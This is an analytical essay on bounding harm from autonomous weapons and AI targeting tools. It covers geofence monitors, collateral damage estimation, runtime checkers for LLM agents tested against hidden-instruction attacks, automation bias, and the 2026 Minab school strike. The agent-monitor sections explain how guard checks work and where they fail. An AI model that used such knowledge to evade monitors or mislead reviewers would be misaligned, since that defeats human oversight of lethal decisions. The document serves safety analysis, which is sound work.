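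People also shoot down friendly aircraft fairly often. The United States lost three F-15Es to friendly fire over Kuwait during the 2026 Iran campaign, according to congressional researchers' figures cited in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). On December 4, an American fighter shot down an F-16 near Iran, according to *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026). An autonomous weapon could well make such mistakes less often on average. Scharre's point still seems right about the worst case, because bad training takes years to spread through a force, while a software update can reach every launcher overnight.

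### Limits on use

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, proposes three types of control. Militaries can limit the weapon's targets, task, area, duration and effects, and include a way to switch it off. They can control the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. They can also have people supervise it and intervene. The December 2025 draft from the UN talks also mentions limits on the number of engagements. These measures affect the worst case in quite different ways.

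**Area and duration.** In the earlier example, a munition that passed 20 civilian vehicles had a 2% chance of a wrongful attack. If the search is cut from 30 minutes to three, the munition passes only two vehicles and the chance falls to 0.2%. But if a fault makes the classifier mislabel half of all civilian vehicles, the same cut reduces the chance only from almost 100% to 75%. Shorter searches therefore protect well against occasional mistakes but poorly against a serious shared fault. They reduce the possible harm more when a weapon can attack repeatedly, such as Scharre's hypothetical drone, because they also limit how many missiles it can fire.

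**Target type.** A rule that the munition may attack only tanks is useful because civilians rarely drive them, but the rule depends on the classifier. If the classifier mistakes a bus for a tank, the munition will attack the bus because the rule appears to be met. A small warhead is a more dependable safeguard because it limits the damage however the software classifies the target.

**Surroundings.** A weapon with no civilians within reach can't harm any, even if its classifier fails completely, though it can still hit friendly troops. Scharre thinks militaries could probably already use some autonomous weapons lawfully in places such as under the sea. On land, the bound on civilian harm holds only if the area really is empty. A commander may declare it empty, but people who are old, ill or poor often stay behind.

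**Number of attacks.** This is the most direct limit on a shared fault. Suppose the 50 launchers may release only 20 munitions between them, and must then wait while analysts examine every strike. A fault that sends every munition astray would cause at most 20 wrongful attacks instead of 1,000. A subtler fault is harder to catch. If it misdirects one munition in ten, and analysts recognise half of the wrongful attacks, the chance that they see nothing wrong in a batch of 20 is

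0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

The pause also gives the enemy time to move or hide, so commanders will be tempted to shorten it.

Judging by the Patriot missile system, supervision is the least certain of these measures. Any limit needs to be tested with the weapon, in every mode that crews will use. Ideally, a limit should not depend on the component whose failure it is meant to contain. For example, a launcher that holds only 20 munitions still limits the harm if the classifier fails, but a rule against targeting buses depends on the classifier recognizing them.

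### Collateral damage estimation

All these limits concern attacks, and an authority also needs to know how many people an attack would hurt. Militaries already have a method for this, called collateral damage estimation. The American version, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in an instruction in 2009, has five levels. Planners work through them until the expected harm is low enough or they run out of ways to reduce it:

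1. They identify the target, confirm that it is a valid military one, and look for homes, hospitals and other civilian objects nearby.
2. They check whether those objects lie within the danger area of a general class of weapon, such as guided bombs.
3. They choose a particular weapon and fuse, and repeat the check with its specific danger area.
4. They try to shrink the danger, for example by moving the aiming point, changing the direction of attack, or setting the bomb to explode underground.
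5. If civilian objects are still in danger, they estimate casualties from the area affected, the number of people likely to be there by day or night, and the proportion who would be hurt.

The commander then weighs the casualty estimate against the military advantage. If the estimate exceeds the number the commander may accept, someone more senior decides.

For the last level, suppose a warhead is dangerous within 30 metres, an area of about 2,800 square metres. In a town with 4,000 people per square kilometre, about 11 people would be inside that area. If a quarter of them would be hurt, the estimate is three casualties. In farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, the same calculation gives about 0.04.

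These figures are based on the assumption that the target is what the planners think it is. The people inside a tank are combatants, so they don't count as collateral damage. If the "tank" in the farmland is actually a bus with 40 passengers, the estimate is still 0.04, but the strike could kill 40 civilians. Even a 1% chance of that mistake adds as many as 0.4 civilian casualties per attack on average, ten times the official estimate. The arithmetic is the same whether a classifier mislabeled an image or a person relied on an old file.

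The 2009 instruction also leaves out weapon malfunctions and passers-by nobody could reasonably predict. A low estimate therefore bounds the harm only if the weapon works as intended and no such passers-by are present. The bound is probably quite good when the target is a building that analysts have watched for weeks.

The method doesn't suit the imaginary munition well because planners don't know where it will strike. They could estimate the collateral damage at every point in the square and use the highest figure, but if the square includes a town, that figure might rule out the launch even if most of the tanks are in fields. Using the average would hide the higher expected damage from striking the tank parked beside the clinic. Scharre describes the same difficulty with Harpy, whose operators can judge the likely collateral damage only in general, for radars across a wide area.

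### Power, water and hospitals

Collateral damage estimates cover harm from blast, fragments and falling masonry near the point of impact. They generally omit the effects of a damaged object no longer working. In 1991, US-led air strikes cut off most of Iraq's electricity, and water and sewage plants failed as a result, mostly affecting people who lived far outside any bomb's danger area.

Suppose the munition correctly attacks a tank beside an electrical substation. Nobody lives nearby, so the casualty estimate is zero. But the explosion wrecks a transformer that supplies a water pumping station and a hospital. The hospital has a generator with two days of fuel, and the pumping station has no backup power. The number of people who then fall ill or die depends on whether there is a spare transformer, engineers can reach the site safely, and fuel lorries can get through. A planner can find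 out some of this in advance. Proportionality covers foreseeable indirect harm too, so a casualty estimate of zero does not settle whether the attack is lawful.

Estimates for separate strikes can't simply be added together either. If a town has three substations and any two can carry the whole load, losing one does little harm, but losing a second causes a blackout. Planners who assess each strike as if the grid were intact will approve both. The munitions make a blackout more likely because each attacks regardless of what the others have hit. If a shared fault made the classifier mistake transformers for armoured vehicles, the munitions could destroy all three substations within minutes.

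Planners may not be able to predict how many people a blackout would kill, but they can keep the munition away from substations, pumping stations and hospitals. Ten exclusion circles around such sites, each with a radius of 500 metres, would take up less than 8% of the 100-square-kilometre search area. The munition would need only its own position to stay outside the circles, so they would still protect the sites if the classifier failed. They would not protect the power lines and water pipes between the sites.

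## Proofs and checks that run during the mission

To stay outside the exclusion circles, the munition has to check its position many times a second and turn away before it enters one. This is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simpler, trusted component monitors a complex one during operation and overrides it when a safety limit is near.

### How run-time assurance works

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with three parts. The primary controller does the job, and may be a pilot, a neural network or anything else. The backup controller can perform one or a few simple manoeuvres that lead to safety. The monitor switches control between the two. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, according to *Certified Control* (2021). A complex controller flies the aircraft, while a second one, based on the control laws of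 the older 747, keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

In a typical design, the monitor repeats these steps many times a second:

1. It measures the system's state, such as its position, speed and heading.
2. It predicts the state a moment later if the system obeys the primary controller's next command.
3. It predicts what would happen if the backup took over at that point.
4. If the backup would stay within every limit and finish somewhere safe, the monitor lets the command through.
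5. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while its manoeuvre still works.

If the backup works at the start, and the monitor allows only commands that keep the backup workable, then the backup will work whenever it is needed. This holds for every command the primary controller could give, so engineers can rely on the limit without understanding that controller or repeating the proof each time someone updates the controller.

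The monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can no longer stop in time. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² and is 25 metres from the wall can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2 × 8 × 25) = 20 m/s. The monitor must therefore keep the car within the smaller set of states from which it can still stop.

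Wind and sensor errors make the exact path uncertain. Reachability analysis deals with this by computing every state a system could enter within a given time. Suppose the munition is flying straight, its measured position is accurate to 10 metres, and its speed is between 45 and 55 m/s. After two seconds it will be between 80 and 120 metres ahead of its measured position, and after ten seconds between 440 and 560 metres ahead. If that whole range is on the permitted side of a boundary, the munition must be on that side too.

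A real analysis also has to track height, heading and bank angle, and the computation grows very quickly with each added variable, so analysts often use a shape somewhat larger than the true set. The proof remains valid, but the monitor intervenes earlier than necessary.

Engineers usually prove in advance that the backup is safe, which restricts them to simple backups. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16s and occasionally issue unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevent collisions.

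### The record in fighter aircraft

The best-known example in service is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path is about to come within a safety buffer above the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

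Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. The zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of about 0.18% on the failure rate if the fly-ups were independent. If fly-ups on the same flight tend to succeed or fail together, it is safer to count flights, and the limit rises to 2.9%.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, puts the totals at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count includes crashes the system failed to prevent, so neither can confirm the laboratory's estimate that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground.

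A newer system has faced pilots who were trying to defeat it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 test scenarios over five flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Their software mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup, a level 180-degree turn. The backup's share is

λ = e^(−βh),

where h measures how much room is left before the limit and β is a positive constant. Far from the limit λ is almost zero, and at the limit it is 1, so the backup has full control.

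Pilots repeatedly tried to cross a geofence (a boundary that software enforces), descend below 18,700 feet, climb above 22,700 feet and pull more than 4 g. The aircraft stayed within the geofence and altitude limits every time, but exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g. The researchers had limited the g that the software commanded, but the real aircraft overshot those commands, which the aircraft in their simplified model never does. Their proof was correct for the model, so a user also needs evidence of how far the model differs from the real aircraft.

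The primary controller in these flights was human. A neural network had that role only in an earlier simulation of the X-62A, described in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024). AI agents have flown the real aircraft, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2023), reported some differences from the simulations. Edwards Air Force Base reported that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. No single version could therefore be tested for long. The military's media service, DVIDS, reported that safety pilots could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

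Testers can check a neural network's monitor without waiting for the network to misbehave, because a scripted controller can repeatedly steer straight for the monitor's limit. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned flight test, included runs with a scripted controller as well as with the network.

### A geofence for the munition

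Suppose the munition flies at 50 m/s, takes two seconds to detect the boundary and begin its turn, and needs 200 metres to turn. Its monitor must start the turn at least

50 × 2 + 200 = 300 metres

before the boundary. The turning room comes from physics. An aircraft at speed V and bank angle φ turns with a radius of V²/(g tan φ), which is 200 metres at 50 m/s and a bank of about 52 degrees. The 300 metres assume still air. A steady tailwind of 15 m/s would raise the margin to about 430.

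The calculation also assumes that the munition knows where it is. If jamming can shift its estimated position by up to 500 metres, the margin grows to 800. The table shows how this affects the 100-square-kilometre search area and the ten exclusion circles of 500 metres' radius, assuming that the circles and their margins don't overlap and lie within the square:

| Position error | Margin | Part of the square far enough from its outer boundary | Part taken up by the circles and their margins |
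|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 300 m | 88% | 20% |
| Up to 500 m | 800 m | 71% | 53% |
| Unknown | None is valid | None | All |

An enemy can cause an unknown position error by transmitting false satellite signals. The munition could then compute a precise position that is kilometres from the true one, and its software would show it inside the fence while it flew over a town.

Inertial sensors, which track movement without outside signals, can help for a while. If their error grows by at most one metre per second, it could reach 500 metres after a little over eight minutes, and the monitor must then end the search. That limit on error growth needs to be justified with tests.

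The backup also needs somewhere to finish. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that fixed-wing aircraft circle in a safe place, but a munition can circle only until its fuel runs out, so it needs a disposal area that is reliably empty. If that area is in one corner of the square, the opposite corner is 14 km away, or almost five minutes' flight. The monitor must therefore reserve that much of the 30 minutes' fuel for a munition in the far corner.

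Designers also have to decide what happens when a sensor fails. Auto GCAS does not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which makes sense because the pilot is still flying. The munition has no pilot, so it must stop the attack if it can no longer determine its position.

### What a proof can cover

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program meets a written specification. For the munition, some limits suit this method much better than others:

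| Limit | What the monitor measures | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Place: stay inside the square and outside the circles | Position, speed and heading | A maximum position error and wind speed |
| Time: make no attack after 30 minutes | A clock | The clock is accurate |
| Speed: stay below 55 m/s | Airspeed | A maximum sensor error |
| Releases: launch no more than 20 | A counter | Nothing can launch without passing the counter |
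| Target: attack only tanks | Nothing that settles the question | No usable specification exists |

The last row differs because a proof needs a specification in terms the monitor can measure. "Position is inside the square" can be specified using coordinates. To specify "the object is a tank", someone would have to say which patterns of pixels are tanks, in every light and from every angle. Nobody can write that down, so developers train classifiers instead. Analysts can sometimes prove that small changes to a particular image won't change its label, but this doesn't show that the label is correct.

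Measurable substitutes, such as length, can help. A rule against attacking anything longer than 11 metres would spare a 12-metre bus if the munition could measure length to within a metre, but it wouldn't spare a shorter vehicle such as a tractor.

A different kind of sensor could also check the classifier. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends run-time assurance from control to perception. It builds on the idea of combining different algorithms or sensors, which share fewer faults than copies of the same one. A heat sensor might well catch some of the camera's mistakes, but testers would have to measure how often both are wrong at the same time, so the result would be a statistical bound.

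Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-argument templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. In these templates, three guards surround a machine-learning component and monitor the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the munition, they might check the light level, the satellite receiver and the course. Assessors using the templates also list "defeaters", or reasons to doubt each claim. An obvious defeater here is that the monitor and the autopilot might share a receiver, so one false signal would give both the wrong position.

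### Rules for agents

An agent's output is only text until software turns it into a tool call, such as a database query, a message or an order. A checker can run at that point and block any call that breaks a rule. Richard and colleagues' survey of such methods covers languages for writing precise rules, such as rules about which kinds of action need prior authorisation.

The earlier rule against moving a screening unit within six hours of an attack would suit a checker, because a database can hold the list of screening units and the time of the attack. "Keep the main attack protected" would not suit one because, as Richard and colleagues point out, a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than a provable property.

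Some rules concern the order of actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must send a confirmation after every refund. The paper's monitor can reject a forbidden action before it runs, but can't carry out a required one for the agent. If the confirmation is still missing at the end of the session, the monitor reminds the agent, and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send it. A monitor would have the same limit with a planning agent that must warn a neighbouring unit of every change.

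*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) has the agent submit a proposed proof with each tool call. Its main theorem is that, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits, everything the system executes complies with the contract from start to finish. As with the geofence, this guarantee holds however the agent reasons, but it depends on four assumptions and on models of what the tools do. The checker may also reject a harmless call, because it accepts only calls that can be shown to comply from the limited information it has.

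Another approach is to prove the policy correct before the mission and check each action against it during the mission. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a plain English request into a short program and a list of conditions the program must satisfy. A conventional verifier then checks the proof that the program satisfies them. Before each action, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the agent's data, and the program allows or blocks the action.

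Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard with four models on a benchmark of attacks such as hidden instructions. Without a defence, 50% to 64% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model, and with VeriGuard none did. But a simpler guard, in which a language model only checked whether each action broke the policy, also stopped every attack. Agents completed more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard than with the simpler guard (85% against 68% for Claude Sonnet 4). The benchmark therefore doesn't show that the proof itself made the agents safer, and an enemy would write attacks that no benchmark contains.

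The proof also covers only the program. The researchers acknowledge that a person must check whether the conditions match what the user meant, because a language model wrote them. The extracted facts can also be wrong. Suppose a program provably blocks strikes within 500 metres of any school it has on record. If the model overlooks a school, or an old file lists it as a barracks, the program will allow a strike near it and the proof will still be valid.

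Behavioural contracts accept that an agent won't comply every time. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, divide rules into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly. An agent satisfies a (p, δ, k) contract if both of these hold:

- With probability at least p, it obeys every hard rule at every step of a session.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below 1 − δ, the share recovers to that level within k steps.

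With p = 0.95, a headquarters that runs 100 planning sessions a day could average up to five a day that break a hard rule. That may be tolerable for draft supply plans, but not for strike orders unless something else blocks the violation. Checking each action takes under 10 milliseconds for fewer than 100 rules. The certificate applies only to the mix of missions, model versions and arrangement of agents in the test.

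Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested whether a second agent provides independent protection. In 18,000 missions, one agent handed work to another. When the two were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions in which at least one did. If each copy fails on 39% of missions, which is about the rate they measured, both would fail on 15% of missions if their failures were independent, but on about 37% with this much overlap. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap. An agent that reviews plans written by a copy of itself therefore adds much less safety than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

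### False alarms and blocked defences

Operators may switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from this that an automatic recovery wouldn't annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single unneeded recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. A commander whose munitions keep abandoning good targets would also be tempted to turn the monitor off, or to reduce its safety margins.

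How many tasks an agent can still complete depends partly on what the checker does after it finds a violation. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses in tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash under attack. Ending the whole task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Blocking only the offending action raised task success to 38%. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised task success to 62%, but 12% of attacks succeeded. Combining that explanation with a block on the suspicious tool call raised task success to 63% and stopped nearly all the attacks.

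Blocking is a reasonable backup for the munition because a missed tank usually endangers fewer civilians than a mistaken attack. But for a gun that defends a ship, holding fire can be dangerous. If its monitor wrongly blocks 1 in 100 shots at real missiles, a raid of 20 missiles has an 18% chance of at least one blocked shot (1 − 0.99²⁰). Run-time assurance needs a backup action that is safe in every situation that might arise, and an air-defence crew may not have one.

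Suppose that firing at a friendly aircraft would kill two people, and letting a missile through would kill 20. Holding fire then reduces the expected number of deaths only if the object is more than 91% likely to be friendly (20/22). The monitor would have to estimate that probability, because it cannot directly measure whether an aircraft is friendly, just as it cannot directly measure whether an object is a tank. It could instead enforce a rule about location, such as never firing into a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft. Compliance with that rule can be proved, but the rule would also protect any enemy missile that flew through the corridor.

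## Errors that pass through data and human approval

Militaries usually rely on a person for judgements that no monitor can make, such as whether an object is a tank. If a person must approve each strike, the system can hit at most one wrong object per approval. But officers in a large campaign may approve thousands of strikes, and this requirement doesn't limit how many of those approvals will be mistakes.

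### What a reviewer needs

To stop a bad strike, a reviewer needs an accurate picture of the system, including where its data comes from and what mistakes it tends to make. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse and enough time to check something besides the recommendation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but lacked an accurate picture of the system and enough time.

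Reviewers have less time to check each target when software proposes targets quickly. Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign, according to earlier reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If an independent check of one target takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for each of about 42 reviewers. Planners can spread that work over weeks if they draw up the list in advance, but not if the list changes by the hour.

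Richard and colleagues argue that agents are harder to supervise because they are opaque, adapt and delegate work, so operators understand them less well, have less time to intervene and have more to supervise. They conclude that having an operator present does not prove that there is oversight. They did not assess how to show that supervision works, partly because this would require experiments on people. It would also require a stable measure of the agent's performance, since nobody can tell whether an officer trusts an agent too much while its error rate keeps changing.

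### When both checks use the same record

Suppose that 1% of a system's recommendations are wrong and that a reviewer catches 90% of the wrong ones. If the reviewer is equally likely to catch any of them, the share of recommendations that are wrong and still get approved is

0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1%.

Now suppose that a share s of the wrong recommendations comes from an outdated record that the reviewer also relies on. The reviewer has no way to catch these. With e for the system's error rate and c for the share of other errors that the reviewer catches, the result is

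e × [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)].

The table applies this, with invented error rates, to 13,000 recommendations, roughly the number of targets US forces struck in the first weeks of the Iran campaign.

| Share of errors from the common record | Wrong approvals with one reviewer | Number in 13,000 | Wrong approvals with two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 13 | 0.01% |
| One in ten | 0.19% | 25 | 0.11% |
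| Half | 0.55% | 72 | 0.51% |
| All | 1% | 130 | 1% |

Adding reviewers can never bring the rate of wrong approvals below e × s. Even if only one error in ten comes from the common record, with two reviewers there are 11 times as many wrong approvals as the calculation that assumes independence predicts. A military would gain more from giving one reviewer a different source of information than from adding a third who reads the same file.

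Reviewers also reject good targets. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, 1,000 recommendations will lead to the rejection of nine bad targets and about 50 good ones. A commander who looks into these rejections will find that about 85% were mistaken, and may well press the reviewer to approve more.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with good independent information may not use it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) warns of automation bias in targeting, the tendency to trust a machine more than oneself or other experts. Officers may also forget that the software has already filtered what they see.

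Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the effect in a 1999 experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid noticed 97% of those events. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments were accurate and contradicted it.

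A reviewer who accepted 65% of wrong recommendations would reduce a 1% error rate only to 0.65%. That figure is only an illustration, because it comes from students in a simulator, where mistakes killed nobody, rather than from targeting officers. The events the students missed may be more relevant to targeting, because they suggest that people treat the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong.

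In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a security task, identifying aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not hold for trained officers, but it gives a reason to test whether a short introduction to a targeting tool makes its users more careful or less careful.

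### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three missiles in rapid succession. It reports that after the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents, and that the second missile hit that room. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, cites a Bloomberg investigation that counted two Tomahawk cruise missiles. The public accounts do not establish whether a commander approved all the missiles at once, which would have left nobody a chance to reconsider after the first.

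The best-documented death toll comes from the research group Airwars, which spent months confirming the victims' identities. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* names 157 victims, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 34 were adults, including 26 school staff. The group estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children. A letter from 25 American senators (U.S. Senate, 2026) cites reports of at least 175 deaths, about 120 of them children.

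The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images that The New York Times (2026) examined show that a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. The site also lost its nearby watchtowers and gained three entrances for the public, markings for a sports field and a coat of blue and pink paint on its walls. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school had a website for years.

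People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the school as a military target. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used that data to create coordinates for the strike. A DIA or Central Command officer was supposed to check old data against newer imagery, but nobody did, and in March investigators did not know why.

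Later reports describe several missed chances to correct the record. In 2019, an analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the note in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Analysts reviewed the site several more times without updating that database. The Decoder reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

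The Decoder also cites a report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up, and could still have shown the school. Reviewers may have trusted the label more than the imagery, or not looked at it.

Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that target intelligence was badly out of date. The alerts were built into the platform staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to two of the sources, commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

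In the earlier formula, s may have been close to 1 for this target. Semafor reported that people would normally review a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt this one. Just Security says the military lawyers' review would also not have exposed the error if it started from the DIA's classification. It is unclear whether anyone began target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

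### How well the public evidence supports each claim

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The building was separate from the base by 2016 | Satellite images |
| At least 157 people died | Names that Airwars confirmed |
| American missiles hit the school | Videos and images, the type of missile, and anonymous officials |
| The target database still listed a military site | Anonymous people briefed on the inquiry |
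| An analyst noted the change in 2019 | Anonymous officials |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Three anonymous sources |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Anonymous officials close to the inquiry |

The claims based on anonymous officials may all come from the same few people, so several news stories may not be independent confirmation. The senators' letter also takes its details from the press.

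According to Airwars (2026), the United States had not admitted causing civilian harm as of June, though it had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. The officer leading the inquiry submitted a report to Central Command in April. The senators asked for the full text and an unclassified version by July 20, but the Pentagon had not published the inquiry's findings by late October.

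The in-depth intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike had not begun by early July either. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. Other sources said that Central Command had restricted access to the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers. If so, people still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the interviews.

### Whether AI contributed

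In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was a common human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's sources agreed, describing the base as a target that people had selected in advance, probably from a list built over decades, while the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

Targeting errors have also passed human approval without AI. In 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

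The account had changed by September, when officials close to the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that excessive trust in Maven was one of several causes of the strike, along with outdated intelligence. Maven combines data from more than 150 sources, and some staff at Central Command had expected it to detect old or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

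These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an error has to arise and then get through review. Every detailed account traces the false label to human records, so AI probably did not create it. Maven could still have helped it get through review. Just Security suggests that such a tool may have "laundered" the old classification by giving it a false air of analytical confidence. Völkerrechtsblog argues against separating human error from the software that shapes what people see.

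To determine what role AI played in the strike, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed for this site, whether it showed the age of the data, and what the reviewers would have done without it. They could learn the first two from logs. The third is a counterfactual, and the interviews are probably the best evidence anyone will get on it. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the public evidence does not establish either that AI caused the strike or that it had nothing to do with it.

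### Testing the whole targeting process

Suppose the specification for a targeting tool requires it to import records accurately, combine them and display the result within seconds. A tool that accurately displayed a record listing the school as a naval facility would pass. If staff believe the tool also checks for stale records, and its maker believes the staff check for them, then nobody does. Patriot's testers left a similar gap before the 2003 war.

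Testers should therefore test the data, the software and the people together. They could plant wrong targets in a realistic set of files and count how many get approved. Some of the planted errors should appear in every linked database, so that only an outside source, such as a recent satellite image or a school's website, shows the truth. A test without such errors would measure the 90% in the earlier calculation but not s.

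If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted errors, testers can claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 83% of errors of that kind. But if only 1 file in 100 contains a planted error, reviewers must check 10,000 files to encounter 100 errors, which takes 5,000 hours at half an hour per file. Planting an error in every tenth file would cut this to 500 hours, but reviewers who keep finding mistakes will probably become more suspicious than they would be in war. The test also needs wartime deadlines, since haste reportedly led commanders to bypass the warnings about Iranian targets.

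A simple checker like the one described in the previous section could provide some of the protection. Software can't prove that a building is a barracks, but it can block any strike for which the newest image is more than, say, 30 days old. The rule should use the date of the image instead of the date of the last review, because the Minab site reportedly passed several reviews that changed nothing. It should also block the strike until someone supplies a new image, instead of only issuing a warning, because officers can dismiss warnings. The rule would limit only the age of the evidence. People would still have to interpret it, and a new image would not help if the reviewer only glanced at it.

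### Lavender

The best-known dispute about nominal approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that assigns people a suspicion score. An operator is technically required to review each case before a strike, but reporting from Gaza describes minimal checks despite a substantial rate of false positives (Soufan Center, 2026). Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that he was male, and that the system was known to be wrong in about 10% of cases.

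The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal requirements.

The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the system, so neither account is easy to confirm. If the officers are right, the check only confirmed that each target was male, so the only errors it could catch were women marked by mistake. Suppose one in ten of the people Lavender wrongly marked was a woman. The check would then reduce the error rate from 10% to about 9%. Records of how long each review took, what the analyst opened and how often analysts refused a target would help show which account is closer to the truth.

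Lavender's labels are harder to check than the one at Minab. Anyone who looked at a current picture of the school could have seen that the label was wrong, but no picture shows whether a man belongs to an armed group. Even with plenty of time, reviewers might have to rely on the same phone records and informants as the software.

### Whether targeting tools can reduce civilian harm

The school in Minab also supports the case for better software. Semafor pointed out that an internet search could have revealed the school, and that AI can take in far more information than human-led systems do. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that linked databases and automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps would flag anomalies for a person to examine. In the formula, checking against an outside source would reduce s. If every error came from the common record and the comparison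 caught 80% of them, the rate of wrong approvals would fall from 1% to 0.2%.

This is plausible, but somebody would have to specify and test it as a separate function. The published figures on Maven cover speed and numbers of targets, so they don't show whether it makes strikes safer. Klare reports that observers worry about the speed itself, because officers have less and less time to review each recommendation.

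Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment in which they randomly assign old target files, for which the truth is now known, to teams with and without the tool. They would need about 4,700 files per group to distinguish a 1% rate of wrong approvals from a 0.5% rate by the usual statistical standards. If they planted errors, they would need about 200 per group to distinguish a 90% catch rate from an 80% one, but they would learn only about the kinds of error they planted.

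Field data would have to include the number of civilians killed and injured per strike, with and without the tool, for similar targets in similar places. Someone outside the targeting process should count the casualties, because an assessor who consults the same outdated record used to choose the target will list a destroyed school as a destroyed naval building.

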